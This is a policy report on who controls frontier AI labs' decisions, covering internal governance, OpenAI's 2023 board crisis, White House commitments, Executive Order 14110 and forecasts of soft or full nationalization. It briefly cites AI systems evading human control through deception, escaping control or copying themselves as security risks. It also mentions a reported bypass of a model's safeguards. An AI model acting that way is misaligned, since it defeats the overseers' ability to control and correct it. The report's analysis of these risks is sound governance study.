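# Government and National Security in the Decisions of Frontier AI Labs

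## Who decides at a frontier AI lab, and what a government can do about it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). No state owns any of them, but governments treat their models as a matter of national security. A model that writes good software can also find security flaws in other people's software, and armies and intelligence agencies want the same models that office workers use. Staff, executives, investors and officials have argued since 2018 over who should make the main decisions about these models. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to one of the models.

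The highest level of AI capability keeps changing, so lawmakers have looked for criteria they can measure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, uses computing power. According to National Law Review's summary, the law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), notes that a state agency must reassess these definitions every year because advances in computing could push more companies over the threshold.

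A frontier AI lab decides what to train, how to test a model and protect its weights (the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy), whether to release it and to whom, which uses to forbid, and when to pause. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release, the decision that gets the most attention, as the last of potentially hundreds, after others about which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A company can also use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards. A government that controls only release would miss the earlier decisions and any internal use.

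### Power inside the company

Chief executives hold most of the formal power. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, the chief executive or their designee makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and how much remaining risk to accept. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group.

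Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to develop or deploy next. The board of directors and a body of outside trustees learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger when rivals already have similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that these assessments let Anthropic signal that it finds the industry's level of risk unacceptable even while it proceeds.

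A board can normally overrule the chief executive. OpenAI (2025), in an update for the Paris AI summit, wrote that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testifying in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback. However, the coalition found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff, and a committee without such staff can only act on what the company tells it.

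A controlling shareholder has enough votes to elect the board, whether it is a parent company, as Google is for DeepMind, or a group of founders with special shares. Special trustees are meant to counterbalance this power. Anthropic's 2023 description of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, provides for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who would come to elect a majority of its board within four years. Trustees who do not profit from a release are freer to oppose it, but electing directors takes too long to stop an imminent release.

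Written rules can also leave open who has to apply them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for its go/no-go rules, which require it to restrict a model it cannot deploy safely and pause development of one it cannot secure. It scored 0% on whether it named a person responsible for each risk.

### Pressure from outside

Outsiders can rarely veto a lab's decision, but many can impose serious consequences for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to make a difference. Independent evaluators can look for problems and warn about them, but that falls well short of control.

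Financial pressure mostly pushes labs to move faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs products to sell. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that the industry borrows far more than it earns, which leaves the labs dependent on the market's confidence. Investors can therefore influence a decision to pause without instructing anyone.

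Competition adds to this pressure, and the companies' own rules take it into account. Anthropic commits to delaying highly capable models when safety requires it, if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures. Elsewhere it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. OpenAI's framework lets it relax safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

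Cloud suppliers, which rent data centers to the labs, matter more than their low profile suggests. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* relays press reports that Amazon Web Services alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the Anthropic model that the government restricted in June 2026. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited.

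Staff can refuse work, report breaches or resign, and their leverage depends on what they know. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Customers can leave, or set terms if they are large enough. Courts can force the disclosure of facts, as the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman did with Kolter's testimony. State governments also have leverage, because companies need their permission for certain changes. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let OpenAI restructure. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security.

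### The involvement scale

National governments have stronger tools. The scale below orders them by how directly they intervene in a particular lab's decisions. The scale is specific to this report, and no government or research body uses it. The examples for levels 1, 2 and 4 come from The Cairo Review; the one for level 3 is invented.

| Level | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
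| 0 | Applies general law only | California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. |
| 1 | Tests models by consent | OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on voluntary evaluations. |
| 2 | Buys models and sets terms | The Pentagon contests Anthropic's ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. |
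| 3 | Asks a lab to limit a release | An official phones a chief executive and suggests that only vetted customers get a new model at first. |
| 4 | Gives binding orders on a named company or model | The US government restricts access to Fable 5. |
| 5 | Directs development or owns the lab | A government merges the leading labs into a state project. |

A Level 0 law can still carry penalties. According to CalMatters' summary, SB 53 provides for civil penalties, which California's attorney general enforces. The level is low because the law applies to every company that meets its definition, whatever officials think of that company. Such laws still change behavior, though not always in the expected direction. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European requirements. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version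 of the older framework, and points out that breaking the new one exposes the company to penalties. OpenAI's explanation is that the older document covers practices beyond what the law requires.

Several levels can apply to a lab at once. By mid-2026 Anthropic was cooperating with government testers, supplying defense and intelligence agencies, and subject to a restriction on one of its models. Governments can also skip levels, since officials don't have to make a request before they issue an order. A higher level doesn't always have a larger effect, because a contract that a lab depends on may change more than a narrow order does.

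Nationalization is the state taking ownership or full control of a company or its assets. In soft nationalization, the state gains control over a private industry through contracts, rules and orders, without taking ownership. Cheng and Katzke applied the term to AI in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) and predicted that Washington would prefer it to a takeover. Levels 2 to 4 of the scale amount to soft nationalization if they accumulate. Level 5 covers more than nationalization, because a government could also start its own AI project or form a partnership with the companies, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out.

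The boundary of nationalization is blurry in practice. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president require information from companies, give defense orders priority, and control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might use the last of these powers to reserve the necessary computing for a government project, which would amount to a ban on private frontier training without the government buying any shares. Some writers also define the term more broadly. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, dependence on government purchases and export controls as the start of nationalization, and concludes that it has already begun. Under the narrower definition, a minority stake like the US government's in the chipmaker Intel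 is not nationalization.

### Who shaped the decision?

The scale records which tool a government used, but not whether the tool made any difference. To judge that, it helps to ask who first proposed the decision, what the company would otherwise have done, and what it would have lost by refusing.

Suppose a lab called Larkspur finishes a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Its security team proposes giving the model to forty vetted companies six weeks before its general release, so they can repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. The chief executive agrees to three weeks because a rival's launch is coming up. A Commerce Department official then calls and asks for eight. The official has no legal power to require the delay, but Larkspur has a pending defense contract worth a tenth of next year's revenue. Larkspur agrees to the eight weeks and announces the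 staged release as voluntary.

Larkspur's own staff came up with the idea of starting with vetted customers, so the government was not responsible for that choice. It was responsible for five of the eight weeks of waiting, because the company would have waited three weeks without the call. If the managers see an even chance that the contract depends on their answer, refusing has an expected cost of 5% of revenue, and they may well decide that waiting five more weeks would cost less.

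Larkspur's decision could fairly be called "voluntary" if there had been no contract and no hint of an order, or "forced" if an order backed by ruinous fines had replaced the phone call. The actual case falls between the two, as will that of any lab that would suffer for refusing but could bear the consequences if it had to. Force is also different from influence. If the chief executive had already decided on eight weeks, a binding order for eight weeks would not have changed the decision.

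The US executive order of June 2026 shows how wide the middle of the range is. According to The Cairo Review, the order rejects licensing and offers labs a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to models before release. That makes it level 1 on paper, but several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access and regular consultation around major launches. The consequences of refusing are unclear, so companies have to guess at them when deciding what to do.

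What the company would otherwise have done is the hardest question to answer from public evidence. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. A company likes to get credit for its caution, and an official with doubtful authority would rather not have it tested. Earlier drafts, previously announced launch dates and sworn testimony are better evidence than press releases.

### Does involvement rise with capability?

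The central hypothesis is that governments move up the scale as models become more capable. The first reason is usually the models' military value. According to reports in June 2026, the National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that comes to depend on a model will want guaranteed access to it, and probably the right to override the supplier's limits.

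Rival states could also steal a lab's models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that model weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours. A company's security team is a weak defense against a foreign intelligence service. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded insiders working for a foreign state from the threats covered by one of its security standards because it judged that its models' capabilities did not yet warrant that protection, a justification that weakens as models improve.

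Another argument for government control is the danger to the public from AI systems that help with biological weapons, enable cyberattacks, or escape human control. The labs' own actions support this argument. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release and gave it only to selected organizations, and The Cairo Review argues that a lab that does this has already conceded the main premise behind state control.

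*The End of the Foundation Model Era* finds a precedent in nuclear technology and space launch, where governments kept control of strategic uses without owning the underlying science. But both technologies began under government control, so they are stronger evidence that states keep such control than that states can take it from companies that already have it.

One good reason for doubt is that the state has little capacity to judge these systems. The Cairo Review describes officials, intelligence agencies, cloud suppliers and labs improvising the Fable 5 decision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a more hopeful view, that the law can reach the firms building frontier models without a massive expansion of the state because there are so few of them. That seems right for writing rules, but it is less convincing for deciding whether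 a particular model is safe, let alone for running a lab.

Politics can also reduce government involvement. A 2023 Biden administration order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* records that the government later overturned the order, so federal involvement fell while models kept improving. Free-market opposition also persists. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer argues that state control would end the freedom to experiment that made American technology successful.

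The government also relies on people it does not employ. Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations. If a takeover drove such people away, the government would have the lab's buildings and model weights but lack the skill to produce the next model.

Even a steady rise up the scale of government involvement would not show that growing capability caused it, because investment and rivalry with China grew in the same years and could also have drawn a government in. Better evidence would be an official action that follows a specific new ability in one model and does not apply to equally rich companies whose models lack that ability.

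## Staff, boards and voluntary promises, 2018 to 2023

An early public fight over what an AI company should build for a government began at Google in 2018. Google had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot program that used AI to interpret drone video, and The New York Times reported that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes. More than 3,100 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which IT-Online (2018) reproduced. They asked Google to cancel its part in Maven, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

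Nearly 4,000 people eventually signed, according to the Software Ethics Casebook, and about a dozen employees resigned in May. Academics outside the company supported them. Asaro questioned whether a company with intimate access to billions of people's lives should use its technology to strengthen one country's military.

Google's executives gave way on Maven but kept the option of other military work. Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, told staff in June 2018 that Google would let the contract expire the following year. Google then published a set of AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI weapons but said it would still work with the military (Casilli, 2018, *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*). In February 2025 it deleted the passage that ruled out weapons and surveillance, and two of its executives argued in a blog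 post that democracies should lead in AI.

The three questions from the Larkspur example also apply to Maven. Google's staff proposed leaving the project, and the company would very probably have kept the contract if they had stayed quiet. It is harder to estimate how much refusing them would have hurt Google. A dozen resignations hardly hurt a company with tens of thousands of employees, so executives probably worried more about later departures and about recruiting researchers whom every rival wanted. The Pentagon was only a customer (level 2 on the involvement scale), and it let Google leave. Staff got the company to give up one contract, but executives wrote the weapons policy and could rewrite it once the pressure had gone.

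### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

A company should find it harder to ignore its board than a petition. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chairman; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit stayed in control when the company reorganized in 2019 to raise capital. In announcing Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit's board as the governing body for all the company's activities and noted that the independent directors held no equity. Four directors could therefore remove the chief executive without any investor's agreement. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Elon Musk's lawyers hired for a trial in 2026, told the jury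 that choosing and evaluating a chief executive is a particularly important duty of such a board. According to Piedmont Exedra, he added that the board may properly fire one who is not advancing the mission. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated the affair for the next board, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to fire him.

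Most of what the public knows about the crisis comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its charitable purpose. Musk lost in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The witnesses were defending their own conduct, so their accounts of motives deserve less trust than the texts and documents they had to hand over.

Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes the 52-page document he prepared at the board's request, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had waited until departures from the board left a majority that was not obviously friendly with Altman. Most of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He did not check her claims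 with several of the people they concerned, and he testified that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

On Thursday, November 16, the three outside directors and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*).

OpenAI's directors announced Altman's removal on Friday. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which hindered its ability to do its job, but they gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay as president, but he quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures, including that of research director Jakub Pachocki. Satya Nadella, the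 chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports his testimony that he could not get clear answers from the directors afterwards.

The directors and their sources have since explained the board's reasons. McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises that stemmed from Altman's behavior. Field lists allegations about OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's ownership stake in its startup fund, and the release of products such as ChatGPT. Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But she described her own concerns as entirely about management. The board was trying to get reliable information from its chief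 executive, and no witness has described a particular dangerous model that the board wanted to stop.

Over the weekend the directors negotiated with Altman about his return. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge, but those talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles. According to Sutskever, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission.

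On Sunday the board repeated that it stood by its decision. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts between that evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new arrangement, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. The talks failed, and Tech Monitor reported that the directors had appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati.

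On Monday, November 20, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to form a new AI research team. OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know* quotes their statement that Microsoft had assured them of positions for every employee. Tech Monitor first counted 505 signatures from a staff of 700. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, four days after he had signed the dismissal, and said that he deeply regretted his part in it.

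The three outside directors were still refusing to give in on Monday night, but they gave way over the next two days. Altman returned five days after the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

### Did staff and investors outweigh the board?

The board used its clearest legal power and lost within a week, though nobody overruled the directors, who agreed to leave. People often cite the crisis as proof that staff and investors hold the real power in an AI lab, whatever its bylaws say. The outcome fits that interpretation, but whether it is correct depends on why the directors agreed.

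Investors wanted Altman back, but they had no vote on the nonprofit's board. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that they were still trying to reinstate him on the Monday, and that Microsoft had signaled it would not object. Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, People Matters reports. That may be literally true, but Microsoft's job offer had the same effect as a demand. Without it, 747 people would have had to find new employers separately, and the board could have hoped to keep many of them. The offer would also have had little effect if only a few dozen people had been ready to take it.

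The three questions have fairly clear answers here. Altman, his colleagues and the investors proposed the reversal. The directors would otherwise have kept Shear, since they had just appointed him and had held firm all weekend. Refusing would have left the company with 23 employees. In June 2026, Murati told a Bloomberg conference that she still believed the company would probably have fallen apart without Altman, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

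Even so, the threat could work only if the directors cared whether the company survived. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". If all three firmly held the view in Toner's reported remark, no number of signatures would have been enough.

Not all 747 signatures expressed confidence in Altman. According to a trial report on the website Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Employees with equity also had money to lose if the company collapsed.

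The strongest objection to drawing a general rule from the crisis is that this board was badly prepared. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. They gave staff and Microsoft almost no evidence, and they relied on an interim chief executive, Murati, who would not defend the decision. Field quotes Toner's complaint that Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind". If the board had published its case on Friday with the support of Murati and Sutskever, it might have kept enough staff to survive.

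The common reading therefore holds for OpenAI's staff when a rich company was ready to hire all of them, but it is weaker for investors in general. Microsoft did gain influence over the choice of new directors. According to GeekWire, Nadella objected to two possible directors because of their ties to competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in 2024. One of the two he objected to was Diane Greene, who had dealt with the Maven protest. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The US government had no known part in these events.

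### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

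The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, which brought in companies behind the frontier. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The White House set no penalties and created no system for checking compliance.

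Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' compliance themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

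| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
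| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average score was 53%. Companies did best on labeling AI-generated content, at 92%, but many got those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; the lower figure fits their company scores.

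These numbers measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, no company had promised to publish evidence, and security teams have good reasons not to describe their defenses. The low score for weight security may therefore overstate the problem. The high scores may also be inflated, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even when a company's other behavior went against the commitment.

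It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. Every company published its models' capabilities, but it would have done that anyway to sell them. The July 2023 group scored much higher than later signers, but Wang and colleagues suspect that those companies' existing practices already fit the commitments better. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, direct access to their models. That access is level 1 on the involvement scale, and 14 of the 16 companies had shown no public sign of reaching it.

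### The reporting rule of October 2023

The Biden administration soon added a legal duty to report. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on October 30, the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that were broadly trained, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and could seriously threaten security. Its examples were models that automate powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons.

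Since nobody can measure such abilities before a model exists, the order used computing power as a temporary test. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. California later used the same 10^26 figure in SB 53.

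A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from attack. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and describe the measures it had taken in response. Until official testing guidance existed, the results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and the possibility of a model copying itself.

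Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in one data center with very fast internal connections. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about five weeks at a more realistic third of that speed. The government could therefore learn of a site capable of a frontier training run before the run began.

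The legal basis was the Defense Production Act (DPA), though the order used only the law's power to require information, not its stronger powers over production. The Mercatus Center pointed out a mismatch between this Cold War defense law and an order that also covered discrimination and job losses. That is a fair description of the order as a whole, but it applies less to the reporting rule, where almost every item concerns weapons, cyberattacks or theft.

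The rule was binding but general, so it belongs at level 0 of the scale. It also gave officials no power to stop a model, so a lab could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day without breaking the rule.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He left the voluntary commitments in place. For a time, companies had no federal duty to report their tests under the order, but their unenforceable promises to share information about risks still stood.

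### Who seemed to be in charge at the end of 2023

After Altman's return, OpenAI seemed to answer to its staff and to Microsoft. Nadella had encouraged that impression in a podcast interview, saying of OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". Musk's lawyer read the remark back to Nadella at the trial, and he replied that he had meant the technology. Whatever he meant, the nonprofit structure looked much weaker than it had to McCauley in 2018, when she joined the board believing that it could resist pressure from investors.

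Anthropic was betting that its Long-Term Benefit Trust would do better than OpenAI's board. But OpenAI's directors had formal power and still lacked the support of the people who could build the models. Trustees with no financial stake could be in the same position.

Officials in Washington left the main decisions to the companies. The White House described the July commitments as ones the companies "have chosen to undertake", and even its binding order only required them to report. At the end of 2023, the state did not govern the labs. But the order's definition of a dangerous model already included one that could find and exploit software flaws automatically, an ability a government might want for itself as much as it feared others having it.

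## Predictions that the state would take over, 2024 to early 2025

In June 2024, seven months after OpenAI's board crisis, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would soon run the most advanced AI research. He had criticized OpenAI's security in an internal memo, and the company fired him earlier that year, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In *The Project*, the fourth part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that he expected a government program, which he called "the Project", to be underway by 2027 or 2028. It would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. He thought superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, would follow by 2030.

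### Why Aschenbrenner expected the Project

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with a forecast of what AI will be able to do. He expected the models of 2025 or 2026 to beat people with doctorates at raw problem solving. By 2027 or 2028, he expected AI agents to be automating software engineering and other office work. They would also take over AI research, which would sharply speed up AI progress.

He then argued that superintelligence would determine military power, because new hacking abilities, drone swarms and biological weapons could make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and a lead of a few months might determine who won a war. He thought it "insane" to expect a government to leave this technology to a startup.

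In his view, private labs would also be unfit for the job. A company cannot keep out China's intelligence services without help from American ones, and nobody elected its chief executive to command the world's most powerful weapon. OpenAI's special governance structure had collapsed at its first test. Competition would push the labs to rush through the months when they most needed to slow down, and regulators would be too slow for decisions that changed every week.

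His last premise is that governments react late and then all at once. In early March 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The American atomic bomb project followed the same pattern. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research funding, and a full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

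Aschenbrenner expected several developments to make the US government take AGI seriously. He expected leading scientists and executives to come to agree that AGI was close, and he thought a model might hack critical systems by itself or help novices make biological weapons. He thought a likely trigger was the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the American labs, because that would get every senator's attention.

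Aschenbrenner compared the Project to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so it would not have to look like nationalization. He suggested a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud companies. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could sell civilian applications later, as Boeing sold airliners after building bombers. This arrangement would be level 5 on the involvement scale, even if shareholders kept their shares.

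He presented all this mainly as a prediction. The labs had not merged by December 2026, though the period he predicted for it had not yet ended.

The argument is weakest where it moves from heavy government involvement to a single merged project. Covid showed that Washington can act fast, but it paid several competing companies to develop vaccines rather than merging them. Espionage is a good reason for intelligence agencies to protect the labs, but they could protect four labs as effectively as one, at a higher cost.

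*Against Aschenbrenner* objects to Aschenbrenner's framing. It draws on securitization theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security threat partly because influential people describe it as one. A widely read essay that calls a race inevitable can therefore help start it. The paper also faults Aschenbrenner for hardly considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation.

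### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the report's first recommendation, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. Congress had created the commission to advise it on China, so the recommendation was not binding.

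The proposal was much less dramatic than its name. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels in a system based on the Defense Production Act. A supplier has to fill a DX order before all others. If a chipmaker could deliver 10,000 processors in a month and the program ordered 6,000, other customers would have to share the remaining 4,000.

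Neither measure would give the government ownership. Contracts are level 2 on the involvement scale, and a priority order to a named supplier is level 4. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission offered no specific investment strategies.

The commission also made a weak case for urgency. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the commission's report, nearly 800 pages long, offered no evidence for this. The report mentioned AGI only when recommending that the United States build it. It also defined AGI inconsistently, as both equal to human ability and better than the sharpest minds at every task.

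One critic compared the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Intelligence analysts later estimated that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles at a time when the United States had dozens. This precedent is a good reason to ask for evidence that China is racing before starting a program whose stated purpose is to race, though it doesn't show that China was not racing.

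### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke published their rival forecast, soft nationalization, in August 2024. They agreed with Aschenbrenner that national security would lead the government to get involved, but gave three reasons why Washington would avoid taking over the labs.

Officials would fear losing the American lead, because a takeover would remove the competition that had helped create it. A takeover would also be very hard to carry out. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built their AI teams into the rest of their businesses, while Nvidia, which supplied most of the chips, was worth about $3 trillion. Above all, the government could probably get what it wanted more cheaply by other means.

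Cheng and Katzke listed 13 sets of these "policy levers", each running from mild to severe. They sorted them into four areas:

| Area | Milder levers | Stronger levers |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Government liaisons inside a lab; regular consultation | Seats on the board; approval of executives; moving teams into a federal agency |
| Operations | Reports on training runs and major customers | Licenses for training; bans on some research; central allocation of computing power |
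| Security | Required cyber defenses and outside audits | Security clearances; travel limits for researchers; classified research; a federal off switch |
| Finance | A minority stake; special taxes | A "golden share" that can veto major decisions; majority ownership; full purchase |

They expected officials to respond to particular events with a combination of levers strong enough to meet the security concern but still legal and politically possible. They illustrated this with three invented scenarios.

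In the mildest scenario, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government restricts where key researchers may work and travel, places liaisons in the labs to identify those researchers, and pays for joint research. The second is set in 2029, after US intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones. The government requires labs to work on military AI, demands security clearances, puts its own people on the labs' boards, and introduces permits for advanced chips.

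Only the last scenario, set in 2035, includes a takeover. A biotech startup's AI proves able to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys the small firm, employs its staff, and bans private research on the technique, but it does not take over the big companies.

Some readers replied that the obstacles to ownership would matter only while officials were mildly worried, and that a government that believed superintelligence was coming would find the money and change the law. That seems right, but Cheng and Katzke distinguish ownership from control, and argue that a government with a veto over military uses, foreign customers and security might gain little from also owning the shares. They also expected officials to take several years to become that worried, and to try many of the levers in the meantime.

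The precedents cited in these predictions suggest another route to state ownership. The US government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009, when the company was bankrupt and needed money. A financial crash that left a lab unable to pay for its data centers could therefore make state ownership easier than a security scare would.

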